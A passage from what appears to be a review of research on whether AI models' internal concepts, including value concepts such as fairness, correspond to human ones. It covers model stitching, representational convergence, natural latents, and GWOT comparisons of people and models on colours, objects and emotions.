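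Probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a concept from activations, transferred well. After mapping, a probe trained on the smaller Pythia model was about as accurate on the larger one as a probe trained there directly. Steering vectors were less reliable. Transferred vectors that make a Gemma model answer in another language worked about as well as the receiving model's own vectors for some languages but hardly at all for others. They tended to work better for more common languages.

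The analysis of individual features in GPT-2 is the most relevant to values. Features that track sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while those that track meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. A value concept concerns meaning, so a map that works well on average could still lose the concept the researcher cares about.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted linear maps between three models from different families (LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma) using 12,800 neutral texts. They then used the maps to transfer directions for truthfulness and positive sentiment between the models. Because the maps were fitted without labels for either concept, they could not learn a shortcut for it, as a connector trained on a task can.

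A direction needs a different rule depending on its use. Write activations as columns, and let M_AB be the matrix that maps model A's activations to model B's, and M_BA the matrix for the other direction. A steering vector v is a step in A's space, so its counterpart in B is M_ABv. A probe w gives a score wᵀh_A to an activation h_A. To use it on B, the researcher first maps B's activation back to A:

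wᵀh_A ≈ wᵀ(M_BA h_B + b) = (M_BAᵀw)ᵀh_B + constant,

so the probe's counterpart is M_BAᵀw. For an orthogonal map, the two rules give the same vector because the inverse of the matrix is its transpose. For other maps they can differ, so a researcher transferring an "honesty direction" has to decide whether it is meant to detect honesty or to cause it.

Transferring two concepts in both directions between each pair of the three models gave twelve cases. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probe. Transferred steering vectors had 44% to 93% of the effect of the receiving model's own vector, and did worse than the probes in eleven cases. Nine of the twelve cases were inconclusive under the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance, so they treat the difference as a tendency. The maps also fitted texts about the two concepts less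 well than neutral text, which may account for some of the lost steering effect.

This is fairly good evidence that separately trained language models have matching directions for some concepts, but weaker evidence that the directions mean what their labels suggest. The truthfulness direction came from true and false answers to a set of questions. If the true answers also differed in some other way, such as being more cautious, both models could share a direction for caution rather than truthfulness.

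### Why nobody can stitch a model to a person

A person cannot serve as the receiver, because nobody can feed a model's activations into human thinking. The opposite direction is partly possible. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) describes how Sexton and Love transformed recordings of neural activity and used them in a trained vision model. But this shows only that the model can use information from the brain, and Almudévar and Ortega's definition requires both directions.

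Grant's method transfers activity in both directions between artificial networks, but swaps only the part that affects behaviour. It adds a training objective for cases where researchers can record from one system but not intervene on it, as is common with brains. This may make recordings more useful, but it does not show how the person being recorded would have responded to the model's activations.

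The usual substitute is to predict people's judgments. A researcher fits a linear map from a model's activations to human ratings of the same stories, then tests it on new stories. Like the connector in stitching, the map takes a model's activations as input, but it predicts ratings instead of feeding a receiver's later layers. Success shows that the ratings can be read from the activations, but not that people reach their judgments in the same way as the model, or that the model uses the same information when it makes its own.

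The colour and shape experiments suggest making this substitute more demanding by choosing stories in which the likely cues don't occur together, such as unfair acts that are legal and illegal acts that are fair. The idea behind invariance-aware stitching also partly applies, since the researcher can ask people whether they judge two stories alike when the model represents them almost identically. To test the effect of a concept direction, the researcher can add it to the model's activations and measure how the model's answers change. The researcher can then compare this with how people's answers change when the story itself is made more or less fair.

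## Is there reason to expect that models and humans share concepts?

Maps, scores and stitching can find a human counterpart to a model's concept only if one exists. Some researchers have evidence that systems that learn separately tend to develop similar representations, and a theorem gives conditions under which a concept must translate. Others expect capable AI systems to rely partly on concepts that no person has.

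### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and the networks gradually learn to represent the world that produced them.

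Some evidence comes from Huh and colleagues, who compared 78 vision models with different architectures, training objectives and data. They scored each pair by mutual nearest neighbours, the average share of an item's nearest neighbours found in both spaces. Models that did well on a broad set of vision tasks resembled one another more than weak models did. The researchers then gave vision models pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models.

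The highest score between language and vision was only 0.16 out of 1, meaning that fewer than two neighbours in ten matched. This is still well above chance, since two unrelated spaces would score about 0.01 (10/1,023) with 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours each. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or real disagreement.

They suggest three causes of convergence. A model that must perform many tasks has fewer workable representations to choose from, a larger model is more likely to find the best one, and networks are biased towards simple solutions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends the idea to world models, which predict how an environment will change, and reports some convergence among them, within limits that depend on the architecture.

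Huh and colleagues also prove a convergence result for an idealised world of separate events. They consider a learner that has to distinguish observations that occur close together from random pairs. With enough data, its vectors satisfy

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a | b) / P(a)] + c,

where the left side is a dot product, P(a) is the overall probability of observation a, P(a | b) is its probability near observation b, and c is a constant. If snow appears in 1% of observations but in 8% of those near skis, the logarithm is log 8, or about 2.1. Suppose that each event has exactly one image and exactly one description. These probabilities are then the same for images as for text, so both learners end up with the same table of dot products.

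*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), which considers the Platonic reading unmotivated, points out that the identical tables follow from this one-to-one assumption. Real captions omit most of what a photograph shows. When Huh and colleagues varied how detailed the captions were, more detailed captions gave higher alignment. This result fits their theory, but it also shows how far ordinary data are from the ideal case.

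### What remains after comparison with shuffled data

Larger models can also look more alike for purely statistical reasons. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two. Larger models usually have more dimensions, which raises the CKA they would get by chance. They also tend to have more layers, and researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons and two 48-layer models give 2,304, so the deeper pair is more likely to get a high score by chance.

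Their correction, null calibration, measures how high a score can get by luck. They shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, recompute the score, and repeat this a few hundred times. They then set a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescale the real score s:

s_cal = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0).

If the threshold τ is 0.30, a raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.14 and a raw score of 0.28 becomes 0. The correction for depth applies each shuffle to all the layers at once and again takes the highest score, so the threshold accounts for how much choosing the best layers raises scores by chance.

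Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of vision and language models on 204 pairs. Before calibration, the correlation with the language model's ability was 0.86 for CKA and 0.89 for Procrustes distance. Calibration reduced these correlations to 0.45 and 0.39, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. The models placed the same items close together, but at different distances.

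Their revised claim is that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods rather than a shared global geometry. They call it the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student, and regard it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis because two spaces with the same geometry must also have the same neighbours.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argues that this comparison changed two things at once, because mutual nearest neighbours is a local score that ignores the sizes of distances, while CKA is a global score that depends on them. The paper therefore introduces a global score that ignores sizes. It finds each space's minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and measures the share of links that appear in both trees.

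This score also survived calibration in all 204 pairs and generally rose with model size. Its rank correlation with the neighbour score was 0.968, which You and colleagues take as evidence that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. Part of that correlation may result from how the scores are constructed, because a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree.

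Their test of distances is more convincing. They gave each shared link a weight of

exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / t),

where d₁ and d₂ are its rescaled lengths in the two spaces and a smaller t makes the test stricter. At t = 0.1, a link whose lengths differ by 10% counts for 0.39. At that setting, the neighbour score kept 39% of its original value and the tree score kept 35%. At t = 0.01, both kept less than 6%. A stricter test was bound to lower the scores, but the improvement with model size also flattened. More capable models increasingly agree about which things belong together, with much less convergence on exact distances.

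If the same is true of models and people, they are more likely to match in which concepts are close together than in how far apart concepts are. Methods that use the sizes of distances, such as GWOT, would then rely on the less dependable similarity. For example, fairness might be next to honesty for both a model and a person, but loyalty might be much further away for one than for the other.

Calibration also can't show why two models agree. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some apparent alignment may come from spurious correlations rather than a shared grasp of reality. For example, if wolves usually appear with snow in both photographs and captions, two models could agree about wolves because both track snow.

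### Natural latents

Two agents can make exactly the same predictions and still use different latent variables, so matching predictions don't guarantee shared concepts. Wentworth and Lorell study mathematically when one agent, Alice, can be sure that her latent variable is a function of the one used by another agent, Bob.

Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world that both agents can observe, and let Λ be a latent variable. The mediation condition requires Λ to account for everything that connects the two parts:

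P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).

The redundancy condition requires each part to reveal Λ by itself:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

for some functions f₁ and f₂. A natural latent satisfies both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable portion of the gas reveals the temperature almost exactly, and once we know it, the details of one portion tell us nothing more about a distant one.

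In a smaller example, X₁ and X₂ are two photographs of the same animal, which is either a cat or a dog. Each photograph is bright or dark, independently of the other and of the species. Alice's latent is the species, which is natural because either photograph reveals it and the photographs are independent given the species. Bob's latent has four values, combining the species with the brightness of the first photograph. It also satisfies mediation, and Alice's latent can be read from it. Bob's latent can't be read from Alice's, because the species doesn't determine the brightness.

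The theorem covers every latent that Bob might use. Suppose that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂, and that both of their latents satisfy mediation. Then Alice can guarantee that

Λ_A = g(Λ_B)

for some function g if and only if her latent also satisfies redundancy.

In the exact case, mediation means that X₁ and X₂ are independent given any value of Λ_B, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But both equal Λ_A, and a variable can be independent of itself only if it is constant. Each value of Λ_B therefore allows only one value of Λ_A. In the example, if one of Bob's values allowed more than one species, a cat in the first photograph would still predict a cat in the second, and mediation would fail. For the other direction, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each satisfies mediation trivially. A latent that is a function of every alternative must therefore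 be a function of X₁ alone and of X₂ alone.

If Alice's and Bob's latents are both natural, each determines the other. The result also holds approximately when each part of the world leaves only a little uncertainty about Λ.

The theorem's assumptions are demanding, though. The agents must make the same predictions and divide the world into the same parts, and many pairs of observations have no natural latent. Even where the theorem applies, it proves that a translation exists but doesn't show where to find the variable in a model's activations.

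It is also unclear whether a value concept such as fairness would qualify. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two large random halves of everything people have written about right and wrong. A reader could probably learn much the same account of what people call fair from either half, so redundancy is plausible. But the halves also share grammar, topics and all the other values, so fairness alone would not satisfy mediation. The theorem might cover all these shared regularities together without picking out fairness separately.

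### Alien concepts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define alien concepts as those a machine uses that remain effectively untranslatable into human terms. Other machine concepts that people don't understand may only need a good explanation.

Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings, depends on concepts that people cannot understand being rare or unimportant. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state this as a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form holds that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence of "a suitable kind", and its weak form that they can understand most of it. The paper does not argue that either form is true, and it leaves the definition of "a suitable kind" to later work.

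In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) take seriously the possibility that models have concepts humans don't share. They point out that researchers might locate a representation, measure when it is active and change the model's behaviour by altering it, without being able to say what it represents. Convergence between models would not rule out that possibility, because two networks could share a distinction that people lack.

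Pierucci and colleagues' best argument is that most methods start from a human label, such as honesty or refusal, and look for a matching direction, so they mainly sample the overlap between human and machine concepts. A long list of successes is therefore weak evidence about how much lies outside that overlap. They also argue that a network's internal states have more possible properties than there are finite descriptions to name them, though they accept that whether trained models use the properties without descriptions is an empirical question. This second argument is weaker because a trained network's weights are themselves a finite description of every distinction it computes. The real difficulty is whether a person could understand that description.

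The bleakest version of the argument comes from Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), which tries to explain the pessimism of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. Wentworth's best guess is that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, the hypothesis that most human concepts translate faithfully into the internal concepts of a powerful AI system. If translation fails outright, nobody could give the system human values or rely on it to follow instructions as people mean them, and interpretability would find only loose correlations that break down in new situations. Wentworth gives this view a probability of about 10 to 20%.

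The first comment on the essay, apparently by Yudkowsky, describes a less sweeping view. The commenter would not be surprised to find a recognisable concept of the electron in an AI system, but expects larger differences in concepts related to action, and the largest in "reflective" concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, what counts as easy to understand depends on who is trying to understand it. The commenter counts human values as reflective too. Another commenter adds that many things people value are their own experiences, such as delight or the absence of pain.

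### What human text and brain recordings can explain

A simpler reason for language models to share human concepts is that they learned from human writing. To predict the next sentence of a complaint about a landlord, a model needs some idea of what people consider unfair. It would learn that idea even if fairness were a peculiarity of human minds with no natural latent behind it. Alien concepts are therefore less of a worry for the part of a language model that deals with everyday morality, but the overlap is also poor evidence that any intelligent system would arrive at the same concepts. A system that learned mostly by trial and error, with little human text, might form different ones.

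Vision models are only partly independent of people, because people choose what to photograph and how to frame it. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge a broader bias in that researchers often try to build systems that reason and perform like humans, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

Brain recordings allow a more direct comparison between models and humans. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis et al., 2025) reviewed 25 functional MRI studies and found general, though not uniform, support for convergence. In most studies, researchers presented the same material to people and models, fitted a linear map from the model's activations to the brain responses, and measured how well the map's predictions correlated with the recordings. Alignment tended to be higher for larger models and for models trained on several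 kinds of data.

The advantage of larger models may also come from their width. When one study in the review compared trained language models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, this advantage shrank or even reversed. Another study found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, came close to the best alignment. Models may therefore learn the human-like part of their representations early in training, and further scaling may add little.

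The review's only result on morality is discouraging. Researchers fine-tuned language models on moral reasoning problems or on brain recordings from people making moral judgments. Neither consistently improved brain alignment or performance on the moral tasks. This doesn't show that the models lack human moral concepts, since functional MRI may be too coarse to detect them. But López-Cardona and colleagues provide much better evidence for shared representations of language in general than for shared values.

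### From objects to values

The case for convergence is strongest for things that appear in many kinds of data. Chairs, for example, appear in both photographs and descriptions of rooms, and a model with a poor concept of chairs makes worse predictions about both. But two models can't converge on information that only one of them receives. Huh and colleagues accept that this limit applies to abstract ideas such as freedom of speech.

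Language models receive plenty of information about values from people's praise, complaints and arguments. One commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* uses this to answer the point about reflective concepts, arguing that human behaviour depends on human values, so representing those values explicitly should be an efficient way for a system to predict that behaviour. The argument is persuasive within limits, and it also applies to reflective concepts, because a model can learn what people find easy to understand even if the same things are not easy for the model.

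The same commenter sees little reason to expect these representations to be related, by default, to the AI system's own values. Training a model to reduce its prediction errors moves it towards an accurate concept of what people call fair, but doesn't teach it to treat fairness as a reason to act. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem has a similar limit, because it covers variables that explain how observations are connected, and a variable that only guides a model's choices may not do this.

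A model could therefore contain the human concept of fairness and a separate concept that governs its own decisions. The two might agree in ordinary cases and differ in unusual ones. If a researcher finds a direction whose neighbours match those of human fairness, that direction may represent only how people think about fairness. To find out whether it also affects the model's own decisions, the researcher would have to intervene on it and see whether those decisions change.

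## How closely do models match humans on colours, objects and emotions?

Colours, objects and emotional reactions are good test cases for shared concepts, because people can judge hundreds of examples and researchers know the true pairs. In each of three studies, Masafumi Oizumi of the University of Tokyo and his co-authors built one dissimilarity matrix for people and another for a model, and correlated the two as in RSA. They then matched the items with GWOT, using the labels only to calculate the matching rate.

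### Colours

*Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024) used ratings of 93 colours from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness. Participants saw two colours at a time and rated how different they looked on a scale from 0 to 7. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did the same task in text, with each colour written as a hex code, the six-character label used in web design. As baselines, the researchers measured distances between the colours in two standard systems, RGB, which describes a colour by its red, green and blue components, and LAB, which aims to make distances match the differences people see.

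GPT-4's matrix had a correlation of 0.77 with that of people with typical vision, and GWOT matched 85 of the 93 colours correctly (91.4%). The LAB matrix's correlation was almost as high, at 0.71, but GWOT matched only four colours (4.3%), where chance would give one. GPT-3.5's correlation was lower, at 0.62, yet GWOT matched 11 colours, and many of the wrong matches were to similar colours. These results make it unlikely that GPT-4 was just converting hex codes to LAB or RGB and measuring the distances between colours. A version of GPT-4 that was given colour patches instead of codes did nearly as well.

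People with red-green colour blindness served as another control. Their matrix had a correlation of 0.57 with that of people with typical vision, but GWOT matched only seven colours. The failure is probably due to reds and greens, which lie close together for colour-blind people and far apart for others, because the rest of the two structures is similar.

### Objects

The object study used THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 nameable objects. Participants saw three objects at a time and picked the odd one out. *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models* (2024) puts the full data at 4.70 million choices by 12,340 people. That is less than half a per cent of the billion or so possible triplets, so researchers have to infer the distances. They give each object a vector and adjust the vectors until they predict people's choices. If s_ij is the dot product of the vectors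 for objects i and j, the predicted probability that people reject k is

exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_ij) + exp(s_ik) + exp(s_jk)).

For example, if the dot product is 3 for a cat and a dog, and 1 for either animal and a candelabra, people should pick the candelabra as the odd one out 79% of the time.

In *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks*, Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) ran the same photographs through 27 vision models and measured distances between the final-layer activations. Three of the models were untrained. The others were trained on labelled images, on images alone, on images alone and then labels, or, for the CLIP models, on images with captions.

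RSA correlations with the human matrix differed little between these ways of learning. They were about 0.4 for models trained on labels and for most of those trained on images alone, 0.45 for most of those trained on both in turn, and 0.5 for CLIP models. GWOT's matching rates differed far more. It matched 26.2% of the objects (about 486) for the best CLIP model, where chance would give one, and none for SimCLR, an image-only model.

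Takahashi and colleagues conclude that linguistic information, from captions or labels, helps a model make the fine distinctions that people make. The best evidence comes from two larger SimCLR models, whose matching rates rose from chance to about 10% after further training on labels, with no change in architecture or image collection.

SimCLR's representations had something in common with people's, despite a matching rate of zero. When the researchers clustered the activations of SimCLR models, the clusters fitted human categories such as animals and vehicles about as well as those of label-trained models. But GWOT matched objects to the right category only about 15% of the time, no better than chance, so it didn't detect this shared structure.

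GWOT also did poorly on many of the models trained with labels or captions. Takahashi and colleagues ran it 500 times per model and kept the plan with the lowest objective value. For most of these models, that plan did no better than chance. Other runs had usually found a plan that matched about 10% of the objects correctly, but the researchers could identify it only by checking the true labels.

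### What makes a vision model agree with people?

*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) tests how often vision models pick the same odd one out as people, using an earlier, smaller set of THINGS choices. The two objects with the highest cosine similarity are paired, and the remaining object is the model's choice. Random guessing matches the human choice a third of the time. No model can reach 100%, because people disagree about some triplets, such as a knife, a table and a candelabra. The ceiling is 67.22%, based on repeated answers to 1,000 triplets.

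The training data and training objective affected a model's agreement with people much more than its size or architecture, neither of which made a consistent difference. Accuracy at classifying photographs was almost uncorrelated with that agreement (r = 0.099). After the researchers fitted a linear transformation to the human choices, the best models, which had learned from captioned images or from a very large labelled collection, agreed with people on 60% to 61.5% of triplets. Since a model trained on labels did as well as those trained on captions, the variety of the data may explain part of the advantage that Takahashi and colleagues attribute to language.

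The transformation also improved agreement with human judgments in two other datasets, collected with a different task, so the improvement was not specific to THINGS. But models trained on 400 million captioned images did about as well as those trained on 6.6 billion, and Muttenthaler and colleagues doubted that more data would close the remaining gap.

Agreement also depended on the concept. The models represented food and animals well, but often did badly on sports equipment and royal objects. The researchers tried to use the models' activations to predict 45 dimensions underlying the human choices. Predictions were good for the dimensions that mattered most to those choices and got worse for less important ones.

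### Emotions

Asanuma, Koide-Majima and colleagues (2025), in *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips*, used 550 video clips of about 15 seconds each and a list of 80 emotions, such as nostalgia, awkwardness and fear. Each of 166 Japanese participants rated how strongly they felt one or two of these emotions during every clip, and four people rated each emotion. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which accepts video, estimated the same ratings.

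The correlation between Gemini's matrix and the human one was 0.558, but GWOT correctly matched only 13 of the 550 clips (2.36%). It did better with broader categories. The researchers sorted the clips into ten categories by the emotions people reported, and GWOT matched 50.5% of the clips to the right category. With shuffled human ratings, it matched about 1% of clips correctly and about 18% to the right category.

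Gemini did best on clips whose emotion is obvious from a single frame, such as a kitten being petted. It had more trouble when the emotion depended on context. In a clip from a second dataset, a player offers a teammate a high-five and is ignored. People mostly reported awkwardness, while Gemini's predictions included interest and admiration.

That dataset had 2,184 usable clips and gave similar results. Gemini's correlation was 0.555, with 1.69% of clips and 54.6% of categories matched. GPT-4.1, which saw only six still frames from each clip, had a correlation of 0.486, with 0.8% of clips and 45.8% of categories matched.

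The table lists the main results, along with comparisons between groups of people. In the colour rows, "people" means people with typical colour vision.

| Comparison | Correlation | Items matched | Categories matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| **93 colours** (chance: 1.1% of items) | | | |
| People and GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% | – |
| People and LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% | – |
| People and GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% | – |
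| People and RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% | – |
| People and colour-blind people | 0.57 | 7.5% | – |
| **1,854 objects** (chance: 0.05% of items, about 15% of categories) | | | |
| People and the best CLIP model | about 0.5 | 26.2% | about 50% |
| People and SimCLR | about 0.4 | 0% | about 15% |
| **550 video clips** (shuffled ratings: about 1% of items, 18% of categories) | | | |
| Two groups of people | 0.859 | 16.36% | 66.18% |
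| People and Gemini | 0.558 | 2.36% | 50.5% |

Matching rates are not strictly comparable across the studies. The colour and object studies counted a match only if the true counterpart received the most weight in the transport plan. Asanuma and colleagues describe their rate as the share of clips for which the true counterpart received any weight at all. This looser rule may be why even shuffled ratings had a higher matching rate than the one in 550 expected by chance.

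### Why similar correlations hide different matching rates

If the items fall into 20 equal categories, about 95% of the pairs join items from different categories, so a model that only gets the categories right can still correlate highly with people. GWOT has to distinguish each item from its closest neighbours, which often depends on small differences within a category.

Suppose people rate three honesty concepts 1, 2 and 3 apart and three care concepts 2, 3 and 4 apart, with a distance of 10 between any honesty concept and any care concept. One model has the same distances between the groups, but within each group the three distances belong to the wrong pairs:

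| Pair | People | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness and openness | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Openness and promise-keeping | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Promise-keeping and truthfulness | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Kindness and generosity | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Generosity and protection | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Protection and kindness | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Any honesty concept and any care concept | 10 | 10 | 5 |

The first model has a correlation of 0.97 with people, but its matching rate is 0%. In the model, truthfulness is at distances of 1 and 2 from the other honesty concepts. Openness has those distances for people, so the best matching pairs the model's truthfulness with people's openness. Every other concept is also matched to the wrong partner, though always within the right category. The second model puts the two groups only 5 apart but gets all the other distances right. Its correlation is slightly lower, at 0.96,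 but its matching rate is 100%.

Real data can show equally large differences. *Is my "red" your "red"?* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2025) simulated pairs of structures that all had correlations of about 0.7, but matching ranged from nearly perfect to chance. A low matching rate is harder to interpret than a high one, because the structures may really differ, the data may be too noisy, or the search may have stopped at a poor solution.

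### People as the ceiling

Even two groups of people don't match perfectly, because individuals differ and their ratings contain noise. The right ceiling for a model is therefore the score one group gets against another. A model that reached this ceiling would, by that measure, match people's judgments as well as a second group of people does.

In the emotion study, the researchers estimated this ceiling by splitting the four raters for each emotion into two pairs. The two groups had a matching rate of only 16.36%, so Gemini's 2.36% should be compared with that figure, not 100%. With the scores for shuffled ratings subtracted, Gemini's rate was about 8% of the human rate for individual clips, but about two-thirds of the human rate for categories.

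This comparison favoured Gemini, because its ratings were compared with averages over four people, while each human group's average covered only two. This may also explain why Gemini agreed with people slightly better than the two groups agreed with each other when the researchers compared ratings one clip at a time (0.374 against 0.313). Some participants rated two emotions and could end up in both groups, which may have slightly raised the agreement between the groups.

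GPT-4 appears to match humans on colours more closely than groups of humans match each other. Kawakita and colleagues (2025) drew 20 pairs of separate groups of 128 from the same 426 people. The average matching rate between paired groups was 51%, compared with 91.4% for GPT-4. In one pair, the correlation was 0.88 but GWOT matched only 38% of the colours.

The human groups' averages were noisier than the one GPT-4 was compared with, so this result doesn't show that GPT-4's ratings are more typical than people's own. Each participant rated at most 162 of the 4,371 pairs, so a group of 128 supplied fewer than five ratings per pair on average. GPT-4's matrix was compared with the average of all 426 people, which had up to 16 ratings per pair. A fair ceiling would need two groups of 426 people each.

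The human groups reached 94% accuracy when a match counted as correct if the true colour was among the five most heavily weighted, so most of their errors were near misses. Groups of colour-blind people also matched one another well, at 57% on average, but matched groups with typical vision only 3.8% of the time. Colour-blind people therefore have a consistent colour structure of their own, and noisy ratings can't explain the failure to match it with that of people with typical vision. The GWOT objective was also higher for these mixed pairs than for pairs of similar groups, so researchers could have suspected a poor match without using any labels.

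The ceiling also depends on how people respond. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* used GWOT to compare people's visual judgments of materials with their verbal descriptions. The two structures matched by broad category but not item by item. A model compared with only one kind of response could therefore get a low matching rate even if it matched the other well.

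All these ceilings are for groups of people. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that aligning one person's colours would take more than 4,000 judgments from that person, so the studies can't show whether a model matches any individual.

### Answers and activations

The colour and emotion studies compared people's ratings with models' answers to prompts, not with their internal activations. The colour prompt began by saying that people had described pairs of colours, and in the emotion study Gemini had to estimate what viewers felt. A model could do well on such tasks by predicting what people would say, however it represents colours or emotions elsewhere. Kawakita and colleagues accept that GPT-4's internal representations of colour remain unknown, because they had no access to the model's internals. They also point out that the participants and most of GPT-4's training text probably came from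 English-speaking settings, which may have increased the agreement between people's ratings and the model's.

Only the object study measured activations, so its results are the most relevant to finding the counterpart of a concept direction. They are also much weaker than GPT-4's result on colours. The two studies also differ in the number and kind of items, so we can't attribute the gap to the use of activations alone.

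In *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, Parra (2025) used the activations of 19 language models to predict the brain responses of six people reading 243 sentences during functional MRI. After correction for noise in the recordings, the highest score was 0.65. Models with a similar design trained on proteins instead of text showed no such agreement. Parra also computed the Gromov-Wasserstein distance between one model's layers and each person's recordings, but used it to score overall similarity, not to count how many sentences matched. The results are good evidence that training on language matters, but they don't show whether the model and the brain distinguish individual sentences in the same way.

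The language models tested in the colour and emotion studies have all been replaced by newer ones, and no one seems to have published reruns of the GWOT comparisons on their successors. The results could easily change, as the matching rate for colours rose from 11.8% with GPT-3.5 to 91.4% with GPT-4. In the second emotion dataset, an earlier version of GPT-4 gave usable answers for only 23% of the clips, while GPT-4.1 gave them for nearly all.

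*Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the gap between individual ratings and overall structure extends beyond emotions. The study compared people's ratings of sentences, including sarcasm and Gen Z slang, with those of several language models. GPT-4's ratings typically correlated with people's at 0.60 to 0.90. When the researchers used RSA to compare the relations between sentences, the models' correlations with people were substantially lower, and weaker than the correlations between people.

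## Do models' value concepts have human counterparts?

Researchers who study values in models rarely have human ratings comparable to those for colours and objects. Most compare the models' values with a psychological theory instead, and some use survey correlations or labels that people gave to texts. The meaning of a match depends on which of these comparisons they use.

### The Schwartz circle and the moral foundations

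The most common reference is Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which treats values as general goals that guide people across situations and vary in importance from person to person. According to *Whose Values?* (2025), Schwartz identified ten values in 1992 from a 56-item questionnaire answered by 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries. The ten are power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence (concern for one's own group), tradition, conformity and security.

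The Schwartz value circle reflects how these priorities correlate. People who care a lot about achievement tend to care about power too and to give benevolence a lower priority, so achievement sits next to power and roughly opposite benevolence. The circle is continuous, like a colour wheel, so researchers can divide it more finely. A later version has 19 values, and many computational studies use 20.

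Two values are close together on the circle when the same people tend to prize both, whether or not their meanings are similar. Obedience and independence are far apart on the circle, but a discussion of one is likely to mention the other. A model could therefore represent them close together even if it understands both concepts as people do.

Moral Foundations Theory, associated with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, explains moral judgment through a small set of intuitive concerns, usually care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Some versions add liberty, and a recent revision splits fairness into equality and proportionality. The theory groups care and fairness as "individualizing" foundations, which protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity as "binding" foundations, which hold groups together. It specifies no distances between foundations, so it makes fewer predictions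 than the circle does. Some psychologists reject the list and argue that moral judgments are mostly based on perceived harm.

### From contrasting texts to value directions

Researchers usually find a value direction by applying the subtraction method to pairs of texts that differ in that value. In *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) paired harmless instructions with harmful ones, such as how to make breakfast and how to make a bomb. They then tested whether they could use the resulting direction to identify the harmful instruction in a new pair.

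The study tested whether directions in the models could separate labelled texts for seven concepts, including fairness and truthfulness, in 16 languages. Even the smallest models averaged above 65% accuracy in the languages they had learned, where guessing would give 50%. In one Llama 2 model, the English directions differed noticeably from those in other languages, so a model may not have a single direction for fairness. The only human data were the labels on the texts, so the study shows that models can separate the labelled examples, but not that the seven concepts relate to each other as they do for people.

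### Twenty value directions compared with the circle

*Steering Geometry* (September 2026) tests those relations. Its dataset has 26,428 examples covering 20 values. Each example has a question, an answer that expresses one of the values and an answer intended to be neutral. Most examples come from a collection of arguments that crowdworkers had labelled with the values they express. The researchers turned each argument's conclusion into a question, used its supporting premise as the answer expressing the value and had a language model write the neutral answer. In a manual check of 100 generated answers, 89 were valid.

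The researchers computed one direction per value from 200 examples, most of which went into building it and the rest into testing it. They subtracted the average of all 20 directions from each one, then calculated the cosine between every two. The theory's prediction for two values k steps apart on the circle is

T = cos(k × 18°),

which gives 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values a quarter of the circle apart and −1 for opposites such as dominance over others and caring for one's group. The score is the rank correlation between the 190 cosines and the 190 predictions.

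Subtracting the average value direction is sensible because the first answer in an example usually supports a proposal and the second usually raises an objection, so every direction may contain a component for agreement that has nothing to do with values. But the subtraction also forces some cosines to be negative. A negative cosine between dominance and caring shows that they differ from the average in opposing ways, but not that the model treats them as opposites.

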